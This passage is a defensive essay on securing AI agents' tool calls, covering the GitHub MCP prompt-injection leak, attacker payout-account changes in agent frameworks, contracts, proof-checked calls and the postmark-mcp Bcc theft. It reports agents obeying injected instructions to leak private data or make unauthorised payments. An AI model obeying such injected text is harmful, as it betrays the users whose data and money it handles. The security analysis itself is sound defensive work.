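GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. The researchers set up a user with a public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed a malicious one. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduces its wording in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In the issue, the researchers complained that the project's author was not widely recognised, and asked the reader to fix this by going through the README files of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter.

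The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent found the malicious issue, read the private repositories and put what it had learned into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public project, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

Every tool came from GitHub's official server, and no one had poisoned a tool description. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking them. This was a single demonstration on a 2025 model, with no reported success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work today.

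The user was allowed to read the private repositories and post in the public one, so a program that compared each call with the user's permissions would have approved them all. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server, and proposes a rule, applied outside the server, that limits the agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also block a legitimate request to copy a fix from one project to another.

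A few months later, GitHub (2025) announced a scanner that looks for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scanner protects credentials but not other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

### Where the comparison with the compiler fails

The GitHub attack and the Instagram attack differ in a way that Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make precise. Let R be the set of permissions, so that (a, b) ∈ R means a may access b. In their terms, an agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

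(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, so it answers. The remedy is for the agent to run the query with the employee's permissions, not its own.

Prompt injection from outside content, by contrast, occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. If a user asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it is not prompt injection because it is what the user wanted.

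The GitHub attack meets only the second definition. It still involves a confused deputy in the broader sense, because the stranger who filed the issue had no right to the private repositories. But the narrow definition is useful for identifying which remedy will work, because a monitor can look up the user's permissions in a table, while no table records whether a call serves the user's purpose. Siu and colleagues represent that judgement with an "oracle", a function they assume gives the right answer, and they do not claim that anyone can build a perfect one.

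The compiler's job also never changed. It wrote debugging output to the file it was given, so letting it specify which access right it was using was enough to protect BILL. But text can give an agent a new job, so having separate keys for email and payments doesn't make the agent safer if a stranger's message can add a payment to its task.

For this reason, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only make attacks on a language model less likely and limit the damage. The post recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the GitHub agent would have lost access to the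 private repositories as soon as it read the stranger's issue. I think this is the right instinct, but the rule would also block useful work. An agent that read an outsider's invoice, for example, could no longer pay it.

Another idea is to tie each call to the user's request. SC Media's *After the identity fix* proposes that a program outside the model sign a record of the request and the operation it calls for. A tool would then refuse any call for a different operation. If the user had asked for a summary of a PDF, hidden text in the PDF could not trigger a password reset. But in Invariant's email attack on Cursor, the user did ask the agent to send an email and only the address was wrong, so catching the attack would require checking the call's arguments too.

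### What agent frameworks check

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that runs the loop and passes the model's proposed calls to the tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of three frameworks and found that none of them, by default, checks a call's argument values against a policy before running the tool. All three do limit which tools the agent gets. The paper calls this "capability gating", but the term is unrelated to Hardy's capabilities.

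| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | The tool exists, and the arguments usually have the right form | Whether the values are allowed; developers can add a human approval step |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are allowed; a person approves calls only if the tool's author has programmed this |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list, and the account key permits it | Whether the amount, customer and redirect address are allowed |

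The Stripe toolkit has the most serious gap, because it moves money. The audit did not cover Stripe's hosted server, which may have further checks, and it doesn't show how many companies have added their own. The developer of a general library can't know which accounts a shop pays, so it is reasonable to leave that rule to the shop. But a framework could refuse to run a payment tool until somebody had supplied a rule, and these three run it without one.

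Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap on a simulated shop. The test used fixed text in place of a deceived model's output. This text contained a proposal to change the shop's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The account number was well formed, and LangChain made the change.

The paper's companion test of 27 models measured how often real models propose such calls. Twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call in 60.3% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 18.9%. Individual models ranged from 100% for GPT-4o-mini to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Rates also varied with the wording of the attack. GLM-4.7's rate was 28.3% when the injected text made a crude demand and 100% when it presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. All the attacks came from one author's collection, and the test counted attempts, with no real payments at stake.

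### ScopeGate's five stages

The paper's remedy is a monitor called ScopeGate, which puts each proposed call through five stages:

1. Scope: it refuses any tool that the policy does not list.
2. Authorisation: if the policy restricts an argument, the value must be on the approved list. In the simulated shop, the only approved payout account was `acct_MERCHANT_001`.
3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set limit.
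4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that identifies the request. This helps to stop an agent stuck in a loop from making the same payment repeatedly.
5. Default deny: only a call that passes every check can run, and an error counts as a refusal.

No language model takes part in the decision. The operator has to write the policy from data that no model has produced or can change. Otherwise, injected text that can alter the account in a call might also alter the approved list.

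ScopeGate refused the payout change that LangChain had carried out. It also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set, which included account numbers with invisible characters or look-alike letters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. This set had already exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. Checking whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number always gives false, so a rule that only refuses amounts above the limit will let it through. The current version instead accepts an amount only if it is within the allowed range, so it refuses NaN.

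In another test, a model played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. Of its other calls, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a test for false denials, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These are small numbers. If the ten legitimate calls were a random sample, a monitor that wrongly refused 26% of such calls would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. By the same calculation, a monitor that let through about 10% of attacks would have a similar chance of stopping all 29. The true bypass rate could be higher still, because one model's attempts are not a random sample of what attackers might try. The prepared set is better evidence than its size suggests. ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same conditions, so the set's value depends on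 how many different kinds of trick it covers, and testing with it exposed a real bug.

The tests provide much less evidence about whether an operator could write the right policy. A shop has one payout account, so its list is very short. ScopeGate's published algorithm compares each restricted argument with its own list and ignores arguments that have none, so a free-text field could still carry private data out. Two separate lists, one of valid Instagram accounts and one of valid email addresses, would not have protected Meta's users either, because an attacker could have entered the address from his own Instagram account, which would be on the list. To stop him, Meta would need a separate list of addresses for each account.

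## What can preconditions and postconditions on a tool catch?

ScopeGate compares arguments with lists and limits that the operator fixed in advance. Some limits can't be fixed in advance because they depend on what has already happened. Suppose a customer paid $120 for an order and the shop has already refunded $40. The tool `refund(order, amount)` should now pay at most $80, and less after the next refund. A schema can't express this limit because it checks only the form of the call, not the shop's records. Programmers have had a notation for such rules since the 1960s.

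### The Hoare triple

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced the notation P {Q} R, which programmers now call a Hoare triple. P and R are statements about the values of variables, and Q is a program. The triple means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Later writers usually put the braces around the conditions instead. In that style, the refund tool's contract is:

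{0 < amount ≤ charged − refunded} refund(order, amount) {refunded = old refunded + amount}

Here "old refunded" is the total refunded before the call. The rule also needs a lower limit, because "amount ≤ $80" alone would allow a refund of −$50, which a badly written payment program might treat as a charge.

If the postcondition of one program is the precondition of the next, Hoare's rule of composition gives a triple for the two run in sequence. An agent's task often has this structure. For example, a search finds an event's identifier, and the next tool call uses it to update the event.

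A Hoare triple covers only runs that finish. Hoare's example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and its postcondition is that the quotient and remainder are correct. If y is zero, the program runs forever, yet the triple still holds because there is no final result to contradict it. This is a gap for a payment tool, since a call can move the money and then hang before it returns a receipt.

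Hoare wanted programmers to prove such statements by reasoning from the program's text. Most systems that put contracts on agents' tools take the simpler approach of testing the conditions each time a tool runs.

### Who owes what

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) uses preconditions and postconditions to divide responsibility between a caller and the routine it calls. Meyer compares a call to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must pay 100 francs and hand over a package of at most 5 kg. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation to do so if the package is too heavy. Similarly, the caller must make the precondition true, and the routine must then make the postcondition true. A failed precondition therefore means the bug is in the caller, and a failed postcondition means it is in the routine.

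Meyer concluded that a routine should not test its precondition in its own code, because the caller is responsible for meeting it. This would surprise a security engineer, but Meyer reasoned that redundant tests add complexity, and complexity produces more bugs. In Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed, developers can monitor the conditions during a run, but mainly to find mistakes. Meyer's company, Eiffel Software, advises developers in a tutorial to turn monitoring off or limit it to preconditions when they release a product.

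This advice assumes that both sides may make mistakes but neither is trying to cheat. Meyer writes of contracts between "honest parties", and the tutorial says a contract should be "satisfiable by an honest partner". The tutorial also warns against using contracts to catch bad input from users and recommends ordinary tests in the code instead. A contract governs two software modules whose authors can read it and correct their work.

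A call from an agent is closer to user input than to a call from another module. The model may have taken the arguments from a stranger's email, and if they are wrong, no programmer can fix the caller before the next call. Meyer's reason for leaving out the test of a precondition therefore doesn't apply to an agent's tool. The tool has to test its preconditions on every call, and nobody should turn the tests off for speed.

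His rule for replacing one routine with another carries over better. The replacement may require less of its callers or guarantee them more, but not the reverse, because existing callers rely on the old terms. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the updated bank-checking tool required a summary of thirty unpaid invoices, which the old version had not. A host that stored the old contract could reject such an update automatically if the new requirement appeared in the contract and not only in the description.

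### Three refunds

Return to the order with $80 left to refund, and suppose that a monitor tests the precondition before every call.

The agent proposes a refund of $100, perhaps because it misread the order or forgot the earlier refund. The monitor looks up the order and refuses because $100 is more than the $80 limit. It has to calculate that limit from the shop's own records, because if the agent supplied the figures as arguments, an attacker who could influence the refund amount could also influence the limit.

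Next, the agent proposes a refund of $80 because a customer returned the goods. The call passes, as it should.

Finally, the agent proposes an $80 refund because it read a message with a hidden instruction to refund the order. Nobody at the shop approved this, and the customer still has the goods. The call is identical to the legitimate one, so it passes the precondition too. The tool pays exactly $80 and records it, which satisfies the postcondition. Under Meyer's scheme nobody is at fault, because both sides kept the contract.

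The precondition still limits the shop's loss on this order to the remaining $80, however many refunds an attacker triggers. But the limit applies to each order separately, and an attacker who can get the agent to refund one order can probably get it to refund others. To refuse the unwanted refund itself, the monitor would need rules derived from what the user asked the agent to do.

### When the balance changes after the check

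The result of a correct test can be out of date by the time the tool runs. Suppose a shop has refunded $40 on a $120 order, and the monitor reads the record and approves a further refund of $80. Before the payment goes through, an employee refunds $50 from another screen. The agent's payment then brings the total refunded to $170.

Meyer saw this problem in programs that run on several processors. In his example, one processor checks that a queue has room, but another fills the queue before the first adds its item. He concluded that preconditions might need a different meaning in parallel programs, and left the question to other work.

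For refunds, the usual solution is for the payment service to check the balance and record the refund in one indivisible step, so that no other refund can happen in between. A monitor in the agent's host can't do this alone, because refunds made on the employee's screen don't go through it. It could work if every refund, including those made by people, had to go through it.

### Limits that a monitor can check only afterwards

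Some quantities are known only after a call ends. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) study contracts that limit an agent's use of resources such as time, web searches and tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for language models. They cite a report of two agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000.

A provider usually reports the final token count only when a model has finished its reply, so a monitor that adds up these counts can stop the next call but not the one that breaks the budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it. They report no violations of their "conservation law" in 50 trials, but as tested, this law covers the budgets that a coordinating agent hands out to other agents, not what those agents spend.

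Contracts did prevent most of the waste. On 70 programming problems, agents with a token budget and at most three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens on average than agents with no budget and up to six rounds. They solved 52.9% of the problems, while the others solved 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Not all of the savings came from the monitor, because the agents with contracts also had fewer rounds and saw their remaining budget in their prompts.

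A developer can sometimes turn a limit of this kind into a precondition by using the worst case. If the provider lets the host cap the length of a reply, the host can refuse any call whose maximum cost exceeds the remaining budget. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives this rule for paid queries:

spent(s) + κ(q) ≤ B

Here spent(s) is the amount spent so far, κ(q) is the most that query q can cost, and B is the budget. The rule prevents overruns, but it also refuses some calls that would have stayed within budget. It depends on κ(q) being a true maximum, which somebody has to guarantee.

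An error caught only after a tool has run does more harm when the action can't be undone. If a postcondition fails after a search, the agent can ignore the result and search again, but if it fails after a refund, the customer already has the money.

### ToolGate's state, gate and commit rules

*ToolGate* applies Hoare triples to agents that choose from large collections of tools. Its method has three parts:

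1. State. The system keeps a record of facts apart from the conversation, each with a name, a value and a type. For a question about today's weather in New York, the record starts with the location and the date.
2. Gate. When the model asks for a tool, a search program produces a ranked shortlist, and the system removes every tool whose precondition is false.
3. Commit. The system adds a tool's result to the record only if it passes the postcondition. Otherwise it discards the result and tries another tool.

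The gate is a small change to the probability of choosing each tool. If p<sub>rank</sub>(t) is the probability that the ranking gives tool t, S is the record and P<sub>t</sub> is the tool's precondition, then the new probability is

p\*(t) = p<sub>rank</sub>(t) · 1[S ⊨ P<sub>t</sub>] / Σ<sub>t′</sub> p<sub>rank</sub>(t′) · 1[S ⊨ P<sub>t′</sub>]

The term 1[S ⊨ P<sub>t</sub>] is 1 if the precondition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A tool whose precondition is false therefore can't be selected, however well its description matches the request.

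In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what the weather is like in New York. The first tool returns 72°F and sunny, but its contract also requires a humidity reading, so the system discards the answer and calls a second weather service. The system enforced the contract correctly, but the user had not asked about humidity and the first answer was good enough.

The tests used two collections of tool tasks, ToolBench and MCP-Universe. On the repository-management tasks in MCP-Universe, GPT-5.2 succeeded 24.2% of the time with ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. It succeeded 39.4% of the time with ToolChain\*, the next-best method, and 45.5% with ToolGate. There are only 33 of these tasks, so the figures correspond to 8, 13 and 15 successes, and ToolGate's two-task lead over ToolChain\* could easily be luck. But ToolGate also led by one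 or two of these tasks with each of the three other models, and it had the highest completion rates on ToolBench, which makes luck less likely.

The paper also reports what happened when the researchers removed each kind of check. These are GPT-5.2's average success rates over three groups of MCP-Universe tasks:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| ToolGate with both checks | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
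| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |

Postconditions helped more, although they rejected fewer calls. Across MCP-Universe, the two checks together rejected 29.4% of calls. Preconditions rejected 17.6%, most often because the model had invented a value such as a file identifier. Postconditions rejected another 11.8%, and more than half of these were empty results that the service had reported as a success. Without the check, an agent might treat an empty list as progress and continue. But an empty list is sometimes correct, for instance when a customer has no unpaid invoices, and a contract that always requires a non-empty result will reject it.

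These results measure reliability. The experiments contain no attacks, although the paper's conclusion describes ToolGate as revealing how models respond to unauthorised and high-risk instructions. Attackers could also exploit the design. In the paper's video-search example, the postcondition requires a list in which every item has a title and a web address. A video whose title contains an injected instruction meets this condition, so the system would add the attacker's text to its record of trusted facts.

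ToolGate's way of handling failures would be risky for payments. Suppose an agent uses one of a shop's two refund tools to refund $30, and the tool pays but returns a receipt that lacks a required field. Under the published algorithm, ToolGate discards the result. This protects the record from a bad result, but the record stays at $40 refunded and no longer matches the bank account. The other refund tool's precondition still holds, so the system may call that tool and pay another $30. An idempotency key like ScopeGate's would help if both tools shared it.

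The algorithm also tests a tool's precondition before generating the arguments, so it could apply the $80 limit only if the proposed amount were already in the record. The paper's count of invented values suggests that the software checks more than the algorithm shows, but the paper doesn't explain how.

### Contracts inferred by a model

Someone has to write a contract for every tool, and ToolGate's came from the tools' official documentation. *Contract2Tool* automates this by having a language model predict each contract from the tool's name, description, schema and documentation. The model also uses traces, which are records of the agent's situation before and after earlier calls. Software translates the prediction into a fixed vocabulary and rejects terms it doesn't recognise. A filter then uses the finished contracts to show the agent only the tools it needs for its next step.

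The test had 100 synthetic tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and documents. The tools returned prepared results and did not act on real accounts. Averages for the four models that could call the tools reliably were:

| What the agent saw | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| Five tools chosen by keyword | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| Tools filtered by hand-written contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
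| Tools filtered by inferred contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

Inferred contracts thus did almost as well as hand-written ones, at a tenth of the cost of showing every tool. This result depended on the traces. With documentation but no traces, contracts from Claude Opus 4.8 made the right next tool visible in only 84.1% of steps, and in 7.8% of steps the agent saw no tool at all. For example, a calendar search might be documented as returning a list of events, with no mention that the list includes the identifier the next tool needs. With traces, the right tool was visible at every step. But the traces came mainly from correct solutions to benchmark tasks, and a company's real logs would be messier.

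The filter offers some protection against attacks because an agent can't call a tool that it hides. In the test, the filter usually left one tool visible at a time. But these contracts don't restrict the values of arguments. When the user asks the agent to send an email, the email tool is visible, and Invariant's attack on Cursor only needed to change the address.

### If the attacker writes the documentation

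*Contract2Tool* did not test hostile documentation, but its method limits what an attacker could do with such documentation, because the model infers each tool's contract only from evidence about that tool. An attacker can't change the contract of the shop's email tool by writing about it in another tool's description, the technique used in Invariant's shadowing attack.

The attacker can still lie about his own tool. Suppose an agent needs a supplier's bank details. A legitimate tool requires a supplier number and produces the details. The attacker claims in his documentation that his tool produces the same details, requires nothing and carries a low risk. If the model includes these claims in the contract it infers, the filter will enforce them, and it may hide the legitimate tool because the attacker's appears to be the shortest route to the goal. Without the filter, the agent would at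 least have seen both tools.

Traces would expose a tool that never produces the promised output. They are less useful against a tool that delivers real bank details but also copies the request to a stranger, because traces describe only facts in the fixed vocabulary. Catching the copying requires controlling what the tool's code can do.

*Contract2Tool* sensibly recommends that people review contracts for high-risk actions such as sending and deleting, but reviewers can't rely on the inferred risk labels to choose which ones to read. When the model had honest documentation, the labels were right only 67% of the time, averaged over the models tested. It is safer for the host's operator to decide which tools can spend money, delete data or contact outsiders, and to write the contracts for those tools from the company's own records. The refund limit is a good candidate because it is short and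 the shop already has both figures.

### Proof before every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, from October 2026, presents the strictest version of the idea. It returns to Hoare's original aim of proving statements about programs, but requires a new proof for every tool call. The contract states what must always remain true, and the agent submits each proposed call with a mathematical proof that the call will keep it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent works inside a sandbox and has no other way to affect anything the contract protects.

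The paper's running example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent for a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. In an illustrative session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the call. The agent has the hotel rated and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded score. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that call too. Neither call can satisfy the contract, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the agent's bias or the prompt injection.

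To see what the agent has to prove, let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract. D<sub>T</sub>(i, s, s′) means, as before, that tool T with input i can take the world from s to s′, but here s′ can also be a state partway through the call. For every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the proof must establish two things:

- There is at least one s′ for which D<sub>T</sub>(i, s, s′) is true.
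- For every s′, if D<sub>T</sub>(i, s, s′) is true, then C(s′) is true.

The second condition is the safety requirement. The first is needed because "every outcome is safe" would be trivially true if the model of a tool listed no outcomes for some input.

For the refund tool, the contract can require that total refunds never exceed the $120 charge. In the tool's model, a refund either leaves the total at $40 or raises it by the refund amount. The agent must therefore prove that 40 + amount ≤ 120, which is possible for any amount up to $80. The $80 limit follows from the contract and the model, so nobody has to write it.

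The same method handles changes between the check and the payment, because the proof must cover every state that could arise within a specified time after the agent last read the records. If employees could refund up to $50 in that time, the agent would have to prove that 40 + 50 + amount ≤ 120, and could refund at most $30. If employees could refund the whole balance, the agent could refund nothing. This would prevent the overpayment but also block some legitimate refunds, unless the shop reserved part of the balance for the agent.

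An ordinary policy engine has to determine whether a call is allowed, so its rules must be simple enough for a program to decide. The Airlock only checks a proof that the agent has found, which is much easier, so its contracts can include conditions that no program could decide in general. If the agent can't find a proof in time, the Airlock blocks the call even if the call is safe.

The researchers proved that the contract holds at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one, and checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the agent can't bypass the Airlock, and that the models cover everything the tools can do. If a refund tool sometimes pays twice and its model doesn't include this, a call can break the contract even with a valid proof. The guarantee extends from the records to the world only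 if the records match reality.

A contract can also fail to express what its parties want. In one of the paper's examples, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match, so the agent can prove every step and deliver a useless trip. The hotel ratings come from a language model that reads photos and reviews using a fixed prompt, and a hotel could write its material to get a higher score. The proof only establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7, so a bad hotel could still meet the requirement.

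The paper reports no trials of how often agents find the proofs they need, how long that takes or how much work the contracts take to write. Proofs for simple limits such as the refund rule should be easy, since they need only arithmetic. But the $80 refund that nobody asked for would be just as easy to prove safe. The shop could add a clause requiring a return request on file, but this would help only if the attacker couldn't file one.

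## What makes a tool keep its side of a contract?

A monitor can hold an agent to a tool's preconditions because every call passes through the monitor first. It has much less control over the tool. It can test the result the tool returns, but the tool's code may have done other things while producing that result.

Shi and colleagues express the tool's side of the bargain with sets. Let Ψ<sub>claim</sub> be the effects that a tool's definition discloses, such as writing a file or sending a message, and Ψ<sub>act</sub> the effects that its code actually has. The tool has no undeclared side effects if

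Ψ<sub>act</sub> ⊆ Ψ<sub>claim</sub>

The tool's author writes both the definition and the code, so the definition is only a promise. To make it binding, someone else has to stop the code from changing or limit what it can do.

### One added line in an email tool

On 15 September 2025 a developer uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark was not involved and had not published its own server on npm. According to the security company Koi, the developer copied the code of Postmark's official server from GitHub.

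Koi counted fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp before version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy (Bcc) field of outgoing messages. Koi warns of tools that work properly for months before they turn malicious, but this one took about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The developer had deleted the package from npm by 25 September, but that did not remove the copies already on users' machines.

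The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is based on guesses about how many downloads were in use and how much email each organisation sent.

Snyk published the full code of version 1.0.18, which shows how little an agent or its host could have noticed. The `sendEmail` tool took a recipient, a subject, a body and a few optional arguments, but had no Bcc argument. Its only prose description was a short note on each argument. The malicious line was inside the function. After sending a message, the tool reported success and returned the message's ID, recipient and subject. A precondition on the recipient and a postcondition on this reply would both have passed. Apart from the malicious line, Snyk found no notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so the model was given the same definition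 before and after the change.

Reading the code was the way to find it. Koi's software flagged the package because version 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier versions. Shi and colleagues' checker might have found it too. It uses a language model to check whether a tool's description and code agree, then whether they conflict, and uses another query to settle any disagreement between the two answers. But such a check protects only users who run it on each release before installing.

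### Pinning the definition or the code

Invariant Labs advised pinning a tool's definition by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. This guarantees that the model reads the text the user approved. It catches a rug pull that changes the description, but it would not have caught postmark-mcp.

Pinning the code means installing one exact version of the package and staying on it. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would never have run the malicious line. But packages are often unpinned by default. Zhao and colleagues point out that users tend to copy a server's launch settings from its documentation, and that these settings can include flags that fetch the latest package every time the host starts. The code could therefore change after a user has inspected it.

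A pin also keeps bad code in place. Anyone who installed postmark-mcp on 18 September and pinned the newest version would have locked in the code that carried out the theft. The same problem appears in *The malicious server*, a case study by the makers of Herkos, a program that filters and logs agents' tool calls. Their scanner warns that a typical postmark-mcp installation is not pinned and that its calls do not go through Herkos. After the user fixes both, the scanner reports no problems, but it doesn't test whether the pinned version is clean. The case study concedes that neither step stops a server that is already malicious.

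Waiting to install new releases would have worked better here. Koi and Snyk published their reports eight days after the malicious release, so a company that installed only releases at least two weeks old would have avoided it. But waiting depends on someone else examining new releases in the meantime, and it delays security fixes as well as attacks.

### Signing the definition

A signature can tell the host who wrote a tool's definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures to MCP in the following way:

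1. The tool's provider signs the whole definition, including the description, schema, version number and required permissions, with a private key.
2. The host checks the signature with the provider's public key, which comes with the host software or from a trusted registry. If the check fails, the host can hide the tool, warn the user or refuse to call it.
3. The first time a tool appears, the host asks the user to approve it, and stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
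4. If the version number later goes up, or the text changes while the number stays the same, the host asks again.

A valid signature guarantees that a tool's definition came from the holder of the key and that nobody has altered it since. This might well have stopped postmark-mcp, whose developer did not have Postmark's key, but only if the host required any tool claiming to work for Postmark to carry Postmark's signature. If the host accepted any provider with a valid key, the developer could have signed the package himself. Koi describes him as a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, so a user who checked the signature might have found it reassuring.

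Signatures are weaker against a provider who turns malicious later. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that users approve for changing the desktop picture. The provider then changes the server's code to also search the Documents folder for financial files and upload them, without changing the tool's name or version number. If the definition also stays the same, the signature is still valid and the stored hash still matches. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests its back-end service accepts. This would reveal a change to the interface, but neither the search of the Documents folder nor the Bcc line requires such a change.

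### Permissions that the operating system enforces

A host can limit what any version of a tool's code can do, rather than rely on the code staying the same. If Ψ<sub>allow</sub> is the set of effects the operating system permits, and enforcement works, then Ψ<sub>act</sub> ⊆ Ψ<sub>allow</sub> holds for both benign and malicious code.

On Android, the operating system already checks an app's permissions whenever the app tries to use the camera or get the user's location, whatever the app's own code does. MCP servers have no such permission layer, as *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out, and some perform no authorisation checks at all. A server on the user's own machine typically runs with all of the user's rights.

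In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a permission system for MCP servers, modeled on Android's. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. On the first run, the user narrows each general permission to a specific folder or web address. The server then runs in a container, an isolated environment with only the files, settings and connections that the host provides. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't list, the system stops.

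The researchers used language models to generate manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation. Of these, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both, the combination required to steal files. For servers that need both, protection comes from limiting access to specific folders and addresses, and users learn very little from the general permissions.

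The researchers report 80.9% accuracy for the generated manifests, a figure that appears to come from 17 developers who accepted their manifest and four who rejected it. They had sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. A comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand is more informative. The two versions were identical for 28 of 48 servers, and most of the differences were permissions that the generator had left out. Such an omission can stop a tool from working, but it doesn't give a malicious tool extra access.

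To test the protection, the researchers wrote a server designed to steal the user's SSH key. It succeeded without a container. When the container blocked network access, the server could read the key but not send it, and when the container also restricted file access, the server could not read the key. The researchers then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container stopped eight of them completely and one in part. It added a few tenths of a second to server startup and less than a millisecond to each operation.

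None of the five attacks that got through needed forbidden access. In one, a time server's description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool. The time server itself only reported the time. In another, an attacker could send harmful commands to a database that the server needed for its normal work.

A container also protects only as well as its settings allow. Zhao and colleagues describe launch settings that start a server in Docker, the most common container software, but give it access to the entire disk. A user who copied these settings would get almost no confinement from the container.

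### Restricting where a tool can connect

Network limits deserve separate attention because most data theft requires sending the data off the machine. When a server starts, Bühler and colleagues' system looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites, and its firewall then blocks all other traffic. This stopped a malicious Google Maps server that replaced Google's address with the attacker's. The server's code assembled the attacker's address from character codes, so a person searching the code for suspicious addresses would have found none. The firewall still blocked the connection because the address was not on its list.

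The system closes the container's network only after downloading and installing the server's package inside it. Packages can run code during installation, so a malicious one might be able to send out any data already in the container.

The same firewall would not have stopped postmark-mcp, although the Herkos case study suggests that limiting a server's outgoing connections would have. The server never connected to the thief. It sent Postmark a single request with the real recipient in one field and the thief's address in another, and Postmark delivered both copies. Any list of allowed connections would have had to include Postmark for the tool to work, so it would also have allowed the theft.

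*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends containers, lists of approved sites, and a gateway that inspects data passing between agents and servers. For postmark-mcp, the gateway would have been in the wrong place, because the agent's call was clean. The inspection would have had to happen between the server and Postmark, where a program could have opened each request and refused it if the recipients differed from those in the agent's call. That rule applies only to email, so somebody would have to write a different one for calendars, payments and every other service. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* similarly argues that the operations MCP servers expose vary too widely for one permission interface to govern them all.

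### A different policy for each request

A container's permissions usually stay the same while the server runs, but what a tool should be able to do depends on the task. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed at Brown University that applies a separate policy to each tool call, even when the tool is new to the host.

Their example is a tool called `write_file`. Its description mentions only writing text to a file, but the code also reports the tool's name and the size of the text to an outside service. The user wants the tool to write only in the project folder. When the project is confidential, the user also wants it to send nothing over the network. The system enforces this in several steps:

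1. Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyses its code and lists every kind of effect the code could have. This list, called a synopsis, records that the file's contents can reach both the disk and the network.
2. The analysis can't know which folder the tool will write to, because the path arrives with each call. The tool's developer therefore replaces the ordinary file-writing function with a wrapped version, which compares the path with a policy before it writes.
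3. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect that needs it, and that no other code can alter the policy on its way to the wrapper.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the host compares the synopsis with the policy for that request. If the call could have a forbidden effect that no wrapper controls, the host refuses it. Otherwise it sends the call together with the policy, and the wrapper checks the actual path.

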